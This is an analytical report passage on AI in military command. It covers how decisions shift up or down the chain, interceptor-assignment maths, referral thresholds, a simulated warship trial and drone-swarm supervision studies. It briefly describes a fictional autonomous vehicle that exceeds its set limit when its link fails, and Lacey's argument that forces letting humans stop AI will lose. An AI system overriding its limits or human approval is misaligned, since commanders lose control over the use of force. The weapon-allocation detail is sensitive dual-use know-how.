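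The bottom row of the table shows that halving the time spent on each decision works slightly better than adding a second approver. The danger is that an overloaded approver can do this alone by looking less carefully, without an extra officer, a new order or any trust in a subordinate.

### From the telegraph to the video feed

The worry about commanders and information is older than AI. The military historian Martin van Creveld examined it in *Command in War* (1985), with cases from Napoleon at Jena to the Americans in Vietnam. According to the synopsis on the bookseller Powell's site, he found that the telegraph, the radio and the helicopter brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. The one constant throughout, according to the summary at Schweitzer Online, was "an endless search for certainty". If van Creveld is right, better information alone will not satisfy commanders,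 because each new channel also lets them ask for more.

During the Vietnam War, a battalion commander might have had the brigade, division and corps commanders all circling overhead in helicopters, offering advice or giving orders, according to StrategyPage's *The Micromanagement Monster Returns* (2012).

In *Tactical Generals*, Peter W. Singer (2009), then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, extended this worry to drones. He used "tactical general" for a senior officer who uses technology to take over decisions several ranks below. One four-star general proudly told him about spending two hours watching drone video of a compound, ordering the strike and choosing the size of the bomb. In Iraq, four generals told one battalion commander where to position units during a battle. A brigadier general in Baghdad, watching another feed, radioed a special forces captain and told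 him where to place individual soldiers.

Singer's main objection is that nobody was doing the generals' own work while they made decisions that belonged to captains and majors. Those officers could not take over the strategic questions in exchange. A former drone squadron commander told Singer that, in the longer term, lieutenants who learn to defer to headquarters will become colonels and generals with no experience of making decisions.

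The generals also knew less than they thought. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near parts of the US Army's V Corps on a digital map and concluded that the American troops were idle. The troops were in one of the hardest fights of the campaign, against groups too small to appear on the map. McMaster (2003), a US Army officer, argued that spring in *Crack in the Foundation* that there was no basis for the belief that information technology would lift the fog of war.

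AI will probably not give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield either. A report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, predicts that armies will use AI to hide as well as to find, with decoys and fake radio traffic. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the report's point that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it lacks. But an incomplete picture can still tempt a general to centralise decisions if it looks complete, as the map of Iraq did.

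It is harder to establish how often generals gave in to the temptation. Singer collected stories, many of them from subordinates who resented the interference, but did not count how many operations went ahead without any. Two other sources describe the habit, also without trying to measure it. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, told an audience that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* likewise complains that officers make decisions that should be made levels below them, because technology makes it easy to get involved.

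Intervention can also be useful. Singer accepts that nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander, and that armies have lost battles because subordinates misread it. A commentary from National Defense University argues that the American military worries too much about micromanagement. It claims that senior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan failed to spread methods that had clearly worked elsewhere because they were reluctant to impose tactics on brigade commanders.

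A 2017 article in Defense One went further than Singer and claimed that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised control. The origin of mission command suggests otherwise. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it largely because 19th-century technology had made battles too spread out and too fast for one person to direct. The same generals also complained about telegrams from headquarters. Technology can move decisions up when it extends a commander's reach and down when it makes the battle too large or too fast to direct, and AI may have both effects.

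### The centralisation trap

Some of the pressure to centralise comes from the resources AI needs. In 2024, Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* described the case for a headquarters where AI absorbs data from a whole war zone and a top commander directs everything. The most powerful models need large server farms, and one central site makes the best use of scarce specialists. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, added that missiles and cyber-attacks can converge on one target from thousands of miles apart, so someone at a high level has to coordinate them. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found the argument for an "all-empowered theater commander" perfectly coherent and said that such structures can be quite lethal when everything goes right.

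The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* compares centralised command to a computer that sets the temperature of every room in a building from the penthouse. Unlike that computer, a headquarters faces an enemy that tries to deceive it.

Centralised command works best when nobody is attacking it. A central command needs hundreds or thousands of links to its scattered forces, and Chinese doctrine calls for breaking those links by jamming, hacking or striking them. Large headquarters are also targets. Kott said that a command post of tents, vehicles and antennas survives for minutes on the front in Ukraine. Commanders who direct engagements by radio and video make their headquarters easier to find. CEPA, a Washington think tank, identifies radio and network traffic as the main way enemies locate them.

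An army that centralises command will therefore probably suffer for it in war, but perhaps only after it has bought the servers, written the rules and trained a generation of officers to wait for approval. An army that tests its AI in exercises where nobody attacks the network will see the benefits of centralisation long before the drawbacks. This supports the critics' argument by explaining why a force might centralise even if doing so would lose it a war. It also limits the argument, because a commander who has lost contact with subordinates cannot make their decisions.

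### When one commander cannot cope

The main objection is that overload could push decisions down to subordinates, the opposite of what the critics predict. Singer observes that even generals with access to a whole battle have limited time and must at some point hand matters over to subordinates. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 2,000 would have arrived in the two hours that four-star general spent studying one compound, and no commander can watch that closely and also decide everything.

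RAND's researchers reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to ScienceBlog, they expect mission command to survive because commanders are limited more by information than by brainpower. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the US military to look for uses of AI that take advantage of mission command. RAND calls the assessment preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about how wars work, not on a trial of the two kinds of command. It also shows why delegation would be wise, but commanders may still choose not to delegate.

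Data overload could create a need for delegation in China's armed forces, but distrust of subordinates could mean that part of the response is more intervention from above. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) analysed Chinese military writings and found that some researchers there see floods of battlefield data as a reason to give lower echelons more authority. The Communist Party's wish for political control is a reason against doing so. In one future that the paper presents as plausible, senior leaders endorse delegation but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Senior commanders then make more use of "skip-echelon command", in which they bypass the units in between.

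An overloaded commander's third choice is to approve whatever the software recommends. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can together reduce human judgement to a marginal role, even though people keep formal authority over the use of force. In the queueing example, this happens when the approver cuts the time for each approval from a minute to 30 seconds and then to less. The log would show one officer approving every strike, which looks like extreme centralisation, even though the software in effect made most of the choices. An investigator would need to know how long the officer spent on each approval and how many recommendations the officer rejected.

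Whether overload leads commanders to delegate depends largely on how quickly it comes. A headquarters that falls behind every day for a month has time to notice, rewrite its rules and train subordinates to take on more, but a crew that faces 40 tracks in two minutes has no time for this. If its commanders have not already delegated, the crew can only examine a few tracks and let the rest go, or approve nearly everything. Overload during an attack is therefore unlikely to lead to delegation, though commanders who have experienced it might delegate some decisions before the next attack.

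It also matters what the software does when nobody answers a request to fire. If the request lapses, an overloaded approver misses chances to fire, which gives superiors a visible reason to share authority. If the software goes ahead unless someone objects, as Patriot does in automatic mode, the same overload leads to automatic approval without anyone choosing it. Engineers and planners set this default before the battle, and it may influence who or what makes the decisions more than the commander's own habits do.

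Commanders also have to want to delegate. Singer's general thought the two hours were well spent because the general would have had to answer for the strike if it had killed civilians. A superior who delegates is still responsible for a subordinate's mistakes, whereas one who approves a recommendation at least remains formally in charge. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats command culture as the deciding factor for similar reasons, and argues that Western armies are well placed because they have long trained junior officers to make decisions. Milley's complaint suggests that this tradition is weaker in practice than in doctrine.

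Designers can make intervention less tempting by limiting what each echelon sees. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a hypothetical front-line leader who receives a single alert about an armoured column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters keep studying the whole battlefield. The leader has less data to handle, but a general at headquarters still has access to the full picture and could intervene by radio.

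A single commander also need not handle every decision in the same way. NDU Press (2017) argues that the right degree of control depends on the situation, and that mission command is only one option. An overloaded commander might apply that principle badly, spending an hour on the one strike likely to make the news and approving several hundred others with barely any review.

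## How AI is meant to assign tasks and push decisions down the chain of command

A commander who has not delegated authority before an attack has little chance to do so once it begins. Advocates of AI-assisted delegation therefore want to settle beforehand which decisions software may make, which it must pass on, and to whom. This is task allocation, the division of work among people, machines and levels of command, either by fixed rule or by software as events unfold. In air defence, software has to match interceptors to incoming threats, a mathematical problem that researchers have worked on for decades. Someone also has to approve the match, and an algorithm cannot settle who has the authority to do so.

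### Matching interceptors to threats

Operations researchers call the matching problem weapon-target assignment. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out several versions, and one of the simplest suits an air-defence battery. Suppose that incoming missile j would do damage worth Vⱼ if it got through, and that interceptor i would stop it with probability pᵢⱼ. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to choose the x's that minimise the expected loss,

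Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

using each interceptor at most once. The product is the chance that every interceptor sent at missile j misses, assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. Multiplying it by Vⱼ gives the expected damage from that missile, and the sum adds up the damage from all of them.

In a simple example, two missiles are assigned values of 10 and 6. Interceptor A would stop them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and interceptor B with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A is the better weapon against both missiles, so the difficulty is deciding which missile to use it against.

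| Interceptor A goes to | Interceptor B goes to | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| First missile | Second missile | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 = 6.2 |
| Second missile | First missile | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = 6.8 |
| First missile | First missile | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 6 = 7.0 |
| Second missile | Second missile | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 11.26 |

The best plan sends A at the first missile and B at the second, but this depends on the values assigned to the missiles as much as on the weapons. If the first missile were worth 7, swapping the interceptors would be better, with a loss of 5.3 instead of 5.6. If it were worth 20 instead of 10, the best plan would fire both interceptors at it, so someone who made that change would leave the second missile's target undefended without ordering it.

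Norkin also allows for the cost of each weapon and for a cap on the chance that a particular target survives, and either can change which plan the software chooses. Firing B at the second missile reduces expected damage by 1.8 units, so the software would not fire B if using it cost 2 units. In the best plan, the second missile gets through 70 per cent of the time, so a rule that no missile may have more than a 50 per cent chance of getting through would exclude that plan. The software would then have to choose the reverse assignment, which has an expected loss of 6.8 units.

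Timing complicates the problem further. Two interceptors that each hit half the time will stop a missile 75 per cent of the time, whether the crew fires them together or waits to see if the first one hits. If there is time to wait, the crew uses only 1.5 interceptors on average. Companies are now selling software for the offensive version of this problem. Terrill (2026), in *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count*, reports that the head of Smack Technologies said its modelling tool would help commanders sequence strikes over time as well as choose targets.

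As cases get larger, there are soon too many plans to check one by one. Two interceptors and two missiles allow nine plans, counting those that hold an interceptor back, while ten of each allow nearly 26 billion. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact methods become impractical for large problems. Many programs therefore take shortcuts, such as repeatedly making the single assignment that most reduces the expected loss. In the example, this shortcut finds the best plan when the first missile is worth 10. When the missile is worth 7, it produces a plan with an expected loss of 5.6 instead of the best possible 5.3. For a crew with two minutes to act, an error of that size matters much less than a late answer.

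A central computer that does this calculation needs data from every unit, and if the computer fails, every unit loses the calculation. Mammadov and colleagues propose that units bid for targets instead. Each unit works out how much one of its own weapons would reduce the expected loss and bids that figure. The units pass bids to their neighbours until they all agree which unit has won. In simulations, this method produced better assignments with less communication than two earlier methods. Sending fewer messages also makes the units harder to locate.

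Under this method, all units need the same list of targets and target values, but no unit needs to know what weapons the others have or how many other units there are. The units can share out the calculation, though someone still has to set the priorities for all of them.

### Who approves the match

Lozano told Defense News that the US Army's plan for AI fire control includes trigger points at which the software would have to say, "I'm not authorized to make that level of decision", and return the matter to "the human". Lozano did not specify which human. Returning decisions to the lieutenant at the console would keep them low in the chain of command, while returning them to the area air defence commander would move them up.

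A usable referral rule needs a condition that triggers it, a person to receive the decision, a deadline, and a default action if nobody answers in time. The condition might be a doubtful identification, an airliner nearby or a shortage of interceptors.

Commanders can also set the limits for one mission at a time. Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down when dust on the track could reveal its position. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it only sends a short message. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle has to refer the decision to the commander.

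In a larger force, the software must also choose who receives each decision. Routing by role would send a decision about an aircraft of uncertain identity to whoever holds identification authority. Routing by echelon might send a track to the battalion whenever two batteries could fire at it. Routing by workload would send the decision to the qualified person with the shortest queue.

Workload routing seems the best protection against task saturation, but it can only choose among people who already have authority. If a general has reserved a type of decision, the software will send the general every decision of that type, however many lieutenants are free. Even where several echelons share authority, the batteries will usually be overloaded first, and a senior officer with no tasks waiting will seem the obvious person to take the overflow. Workload routing could therefore move decisions up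 the chain during the heaviest attacks, unless commanders have authorised officers at the same level, such as those of a neighbouring battalion, to take one another's overflow.

### Sixty tracks in five minutes

A hypothetical raid illustrates the effect of the rules. Sixty tracks approach an area that five batteries defend under one battalion and one senior commander. The defenders have five minutes to act. The software scores how certain each track's identification is.

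Under the first set of rules, a battery decides on any track that scores 80 per cent or more, the battalion takes those from 60 up to 80, and the senior commander takes those below 60. In this raid, 45 decisions stay with the batteries, 12 go to the battalion and 3 to the senior commander. Under the second set, a more cautious planner raises the thresholds to 98 and 95 per cent. The batteries keep 15 decisions, the battalion gets 5 and the senior commander gets 40.

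| | Each of five battery officers | Battalion director | Senior commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rules: decisions | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| First rules: time for each | 33 seconds | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Second rules: decisions | 3 | 5 | 40 |
| Second rules: time for each | 100 seconds | 60 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Suppose that examining a track properly takes 25 seconds. Under the first rules, every track is examined, although the battalion director needs the full five minutes for 12 tracks and has no time for a thirteenth. Under the second, the senior commander examines 12 tracks and leaves 28 unexamined, while each battery officer works for 75 seconds and is then idle. The radars, interceptors, people and assignment software are the same in both cases, and two numbers in a settings file determine whether the system disperses or centralises decisions.

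Given Patriot's mistakes in 2003, the cautious planner had reason to set higher thresholds, which send doubtful tracks to the most experienced person available. The rule fails only when many doubtful tracks arrive together. A planner could have the thresholds fall automatically as the senior commander's queue grows, but that would relax the standard of identification when the air picture was most confused, and an enemy could trigger this with decoys.

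It would be better to keep the standard and let more people apply it. Properly examining the sixty doubtful tracks takes 1,500 seconds, and the seven officers in this example have 2,100 seconds between them. If the senior commander had authorised all seven to decide on them, they could have examined every track.

Neither set of rules would help when the software misidentifies a track but gives it a high score. The track stays with a battery as a routine case, and the officer there has to notice the error.

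### What the advocates expect

*Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reports the views of senior officers at a conference in Dubai in November 2023. Brigadier General Azzan Al Nuaimi, who commanded the United Arab Emirates' air warfare and missile centre, considered top-down decision-making poorly suited to operations in which information moves fast. Air Vice-Marshal Glen Braz of the Australian air force argued that more decisions will have to be delegated because AI has made war faster and units will lose their connections. Lieutenant General Luca Goretti, then Italy's air chief, concluded from the war in Ukraine that forces must share their data.

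Most of the senior officers at the conference favoured shorter chains of command, but shortening a chain can move decisions up or down. If the force in the invented raid abolished the battalion, the battalion's 12 decisions could go down to the batteries or up to the senior commander, who would then have 20 seconds for each of 15 decisions. Sharing data, as Goretti wanted, would help a lieutenant act alone but also help a general take over. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, doubted that AI would always compress the chain and suggested that forces might sometimes use AI to slow decisions down and think more strategically.

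In their US Army War College article on mission command, Sorin Adam Matei and Kyle Reed give a fuller account of how AI might help subordinates. They argue that mission command needs plenty of detail to go up the chain of command and short, clear guidance to come down. They cite research which found that more information improves people's decisions up to a point, then makes them worse.

In the proposed scheme, software would turn video, reports and sensor data into organised databases, then pick out what each commander needs. The commander starts by naming the three to five questions that matter most. Simple findings, such as a damaged bridge, trigger an automatic alert. Harder ones, such as a change in the enemy's posture, go to people working with the software. A battalion commander who would once have received 40 reports of collapsed bridges receives one message saying that the main supply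 route is unusable and recommending another. Officers with a short, reliable picture of their own situation have less need to ask permission, and their superiors have less reason to worry that those officers have missed something.

Matei and Reed's evidence is mostly about speed. In a simulation by engineering students at West Point, the US military academy, AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. Their proposed measures of success are also mainly about speed: how much data arrives, how long the software takes to process it, and how quickly a detection leads to action. They also propose measuring commanders' trust in the software, which an army could track by how often commanders adopt its recommendations, but that rate would also rise if tired officers approved everything unread. None of these measures records who made the decision,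 so an army could score well on all of them even if every decision moved up to a general.

Software can support a cut-off unit only if it runs on computers that the unit has with it. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) describes a pilot project at the US special operations headquarters for the Pacific. Its technology chief, Bala Selvam, asked senior leaders at the Pacific command to list everything they expected people to do, which came to about ten things. He then went down the chain of command to find out what people actually used. At one point he took away everyone's computers, put their tasks on whiteboards, and returned each tool only when its owner could explain what it was for.

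Selvam and Joshua Hobgood, of Amazon's cloud-computing business, planned small computing centres that would each support a battalion, instead of larger ones built for divisions of 20,000 or more. Hobgood said that special operations commanders would assign tasks explicitly, for example giving six out of ten to people and four to AI agents. Tasks would then be divided by a fixed rule, closer to the troops than before. But the project is still a pilot, and Hobgood's company sells the technology. Hobgood also did not say which tasks the agents would get, and those tasks may have nothing to do with firing weapons.

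The US Marines have a similar interest in networks that would work without a link to the cloud, according to Tucker (2026) in *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*. This kind of equipment meets only one of the two conditions for Braz's form of delegation, because a battalion with its own computers but no engagement authority must still call for permission to fire. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, reports that US Army leaders at a symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 said AI empowers commanders, but that would be true whether it empowered captains or only generals.

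### Trials on a simulated warship

*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes four trials in which Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tested software that allocates tasks among people and machines. Military advisers played a warship's commanding officer, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the marine engineer. The scenario was set in a strait modelled on the English Channel, where their ship was scouting ahead of a carrier group with orders to break a blockade.

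Each officer worked with one to three AI programs. A program called GALILEO divided the mission into tasks and assigned them to other programs. SYCOIEA assessed threats and recommended weapons, and depending on its mode, the operator could accept or veto the recommendation. Another program, CIAO, arbitrated when programs gave conflicting advice, for instance when the best course for using weapons was not the best course for safe navigation. On a real ship, officers settle these conflicts by talking to each other.

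In the last trial, the officers worked through parts of the mission with the programs connected, and then with each program as a separate adviser. Connecting the programs appeared to reduce time pressure and possibly mental effort, and the officers generally spoke to each other less. But in the planning and transit parts, they seemed to understand the situation less well, and they were less inclined to trust the software.

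Delegating work to software may have caused this, since people who have not made a plan tend to know less about it. Cooke and Tate could not tell whether it did, however, because the officers did the connected runs first and may have understood more later through practice. There were only five runs, the officers had little training on the programs, and the programs varied in quality. Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative".

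In the first two trials, officers kept using voice calls to check that the software was carrying out its tasks, because many automatic processes gave little sign of what they were doing. The developers built a display to monitor these processes, but the servers could not run it alongside everything else in the final trial. The system also lacked a single source for the mission's priorities, so some programs had to infer them from the commander's overall aim or the state of the ship. Programs that infer different priorities can work against each other even if each does its own task well.

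Software can clearly divide up a mission and pass work between machines and people, but the trials did not show whether AI can push authority down to junior officers, because they never tested having the captain give up any decisions. The crew had much the same roles as on a present-day ship, and nobody studied how those roles might change.

### Who writes the limits

The first set of rules in the invented raid left 45 decisions with the batteries, but it did not necessarily give the battery officers much power, because someone else had chosen the thresholds and the value of each target. If the software recommends an interceptor for every track above 80 per cent and the officers approve nearly every recommendation, whoever set that threshold has more influence than any of the officers. That could be the senior commander, a staff planner or a contractor's engineer. Similarly, the commander's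 few questions in the War College scheme determine what the software looks for.

Priority lists and rules of engagement gave senior commanders some of this influence before AI, but software can extend it to much smaller matters. A program needs a number for every case it handles, including those a written order would leave to a lieutenant's judgement.

Written limits also protect subordinates. When a general sets a threshold in advance, others can hold the general to it and lieutenants can plan around it. They are better off than under a general who leaves everything vague and then intervenes by radio. Lower-level officers' authority depends largely on whether they can change the limits, for example by lowering a threshold after seeing the enemy use decoys. A battery officer who can only apply the threshold has very little authority, even if the log shows many approvals.

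Some supporters of AI are comfortable with a commander at the centre. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US Army's research laboratory, expect future headquarters to need fewer people, with software preparing orders and plans while people keep the critical decisions. They argue that having fewer people would make human control easier to trace. They also describe the commander, under the Army's principle of unity of command, as a central point of control and a last safeguard. Having fewer people may well make it easier to find out who approved what. In the invented raid, a log would easily trace all the senior commander's approvals to one person, but 7.5 seconds would still be too little time to think.

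In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) goes much further, predicting that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any force that lets people approve or stop the AI's actions will lose. The prediction depends on AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. People would still state the commander's intent, which is the purpose of an operation. AI would then make all the decisions, so lieutenants would gain no authority. Whoever stated the intent would have more influence than any commander today, but could not correct a misunderstanding once the battle had started.

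### Superiors who can watch and overrule

Matei and Reed concede that AI could show senior commanders the battlefield so clearly that they are tempted to micromanage every tactical decision. Their scheme does not remove that temptation, because higher headquarters would still have access to everything.

The first set of rules in the hypothetical raid would increase the senior commander's temptation to take over subordinates' decisions. The commander needs 75 seconds to decide on three tracks and then has nearly four minutes to watch the other 57. Ideally, the commander would spend that time preparing for the next wave of missiles, but Singer's stories of generals watching drone video suggest that some would take over from a lieutenant instead.

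Coordinating several batteries requires a shared picture, and commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, so an army can't simply switch off the general's screen. It could instead make overruling more visible by having the software record each time a superior reverses a decision that the rules had left to someone else. A general who reversed 20 decisions in one exercise would then have to explain why. The army could also use the records to check whether the reversals had been improvements, which would be useful to generals who believe their subordinates need close supervision.

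### Machines as subordinates

Advocates mean two different things by pushing decisions down. Braz, the War College article and RAND's 2026 assessment discuss people at lower echelons, and RAND expects mission command to survive. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to apply mission command to machines too. They call this "meaningful human command" and prefer it to the more familiar "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises the machine directly and can step in. Direct supervision requires a constant connection, which an enemy can jam, and it loses much of the machine's speed.

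A 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army considered whether machines could meet the conditions that mission command sets for subordinates. It concluded that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. Its answer was "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative (acting independently within that intent). Hepworth and colleagues agree about mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. They change the four mixed answers to "yes", but qualify those for shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

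Their main support for these changes is the story of the wounded soldier. Because they decided how the machine in the story would behave, it can illustrate the idea but cannot show that a real machine would perform as well. They also acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has properly defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission.

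In the story, the vehicle's message reporting the 7 per cent detour fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human team, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same default in a weapon would let the machine exceed its limits whenever it lost contact, which an enemy could cause by jamming the link. A safer rule would let a machine that is cut off exceed a limit on journey time, but never a limit on what it may attack.

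Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of briefing that armies already use to check whether a human subordinate has understood an order. In the first, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In the second, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including the risks and how they will work with neighbouring units. These briefings reveal misunderstandings and build trust in the subordinate's judgement. The vehicle in the story gives a similar briefing, confirming its route and limits. But a machine's ability to repeat a 5 per cent limit correctly is little evidence of how it will act in a situation the commander did not foresee.

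A machine's record is also harder to interpret than a person's. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates and qualify them task by task. Nichols draws on published test results and on running dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, which is very different from commanding weapons. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

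An officer who handles difficult situations well can usually handle easy ones, so a commander can delegate a whole job after seeing the officer do part of it. For a model with a record like that, the commander would need a test and a limit for each task, including the ones that look trivial. Nichols adds that a person who takes a post becomes answerable for it, whereas an AI agent does not, so the commander must own all the risk. This may make some commanders more inclined to keep the final decision for themselves.

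## How much one person can supervise

Every referral rule sends work to a person, so the attention that person can give limits how well the rule works. Robotics researchers have studied a version of this problem for more than twenty years by asking how many robots one person can run. Their answers range from about eight to almost two hundred, mainly because the people in their experiments had very different tasks.

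### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines or tasks one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual way of estimating it, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below a set minimum. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. The estimate is

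fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 110 seconds by itself and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with 11 other drones before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 12.

A slow display can cancel out a large improvement in autonomy. Now suppose each interaction begins with 12 seconds of waiting, while the video loads and the operator works out what the drone has been doing. Each interaction then takes 22 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 110/22 + 1 = 6. To get back to 12, the drones would have to fly unattended for 242 seconds, more than twice as long as before.

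The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need help one after another and that the operator never rests. If they need help at random times, an operator with 12 drones has no spare time, so a queue builds up. The formula also assumes that the machines work independently. Taranta and colleagues point out that the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of machines when the machines have to cooperate. For example, when two vehicles push the corners of one box, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight.

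The result also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. If a commander tolerates worse performance and lets each drone go 230 seconds without attention, the fan-out rises to 24, even though neither the drones nor the operator has improved. A claim that one soldier can supervise 24 drones is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the level of performance required.

### From eight robots to 174

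In an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, users directed simulated robots in a search by telling them where to go. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task, and later work has confirmed this.

Becker and colleagues put simple simulated robots into an online game, which people played more than 11,000 times. In one version, every robot received the same command, and players used between 1 and 500 robots to push a block through a maze. They finished fastest with around 130. In another version, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread did better than those who saw every robot. Test players found it overwhelming to track 100 robots individually. One command to 500 robots is still one decision,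 so the number of machines is a poor guide to how many decisions a person is making.

The largest field trials were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at military sites built to resemble towns. Two industry teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots to find and deal with mock enemies. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the Northrop Grumman team demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

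The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured its commanders' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand. The commander launched it in phases, then ordered further tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose which vehicles to use, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Adams told Oregon State University that one person cannot drive that many vehicles, and compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

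Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 scores, 377, or about 3 per cent, showed overload. On 16 November, however, visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16 per cent of the scores showed overload.

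The longest spell of overload came later in the same shift, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which the mock enemy had knocked out and which needed new batteries. It lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, longer than the crews at Al Udeid had for their entire engagement, so a low average over a two-hour shift offers little reassurance about air defence.

The scores are rough. They come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different supervisory task, even though one commander rated vision as the largest part of the work. Stress also raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made the work look more physically demanding than it was. Workload scores also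 measure only how hard someone is working, so they don't show how much that person misses.

The headline ratio also leaves out most of the crew. Other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the software that passed on orders and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones. OFFSET reduced the number of people giving orders much more than the number needed to keep the swarm running.

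The commanders' comments suggest that supervision would become harder if the automation worked less well. One said that when they had to pick vehicles one at a time, they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything at a higher level. At times the network fell so far behind that vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander said. In the formula's terms, interaction time rose just when commanders could no longer trust the vehicles to run alone.

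In the final shift, the two commanders shared the largest swarm, 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, and divided the town between them. One felt that sharing lowered the workload, because the other could be trusted with half the area. The other felt that it raised the workload, because they had to talk to avoid conflicts near the boundary. Two people's impressions are only anecdotal evidence, but they fit the argument that operators can slow one another down, and they suggest that the benefit of a colleague depends on how cleanly the work can be divided.

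OFFSET differed most from real combat in how it identified targets. Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood in for fighters, civilians, bombs and intelligence. A vehicle's camera read each tag and a look-up table supplied its meaning, so nobody had to judge whether a person on a roof was a gunman or a repairer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might add to the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. The trials are good evidence that one trained person can direct around a hundred vehicles, but they did not test whether that person could also judge who is a legitimate target, which is the hardest part of a decision to use force.

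### When the number jumps

Most experiments keep the number of machines constant, but in an attack a crew's screen can go from empty to dozens of tracks in seconds. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how changes in the number of drones affect workload in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), which covers two studies at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham with 34 participants recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and then rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

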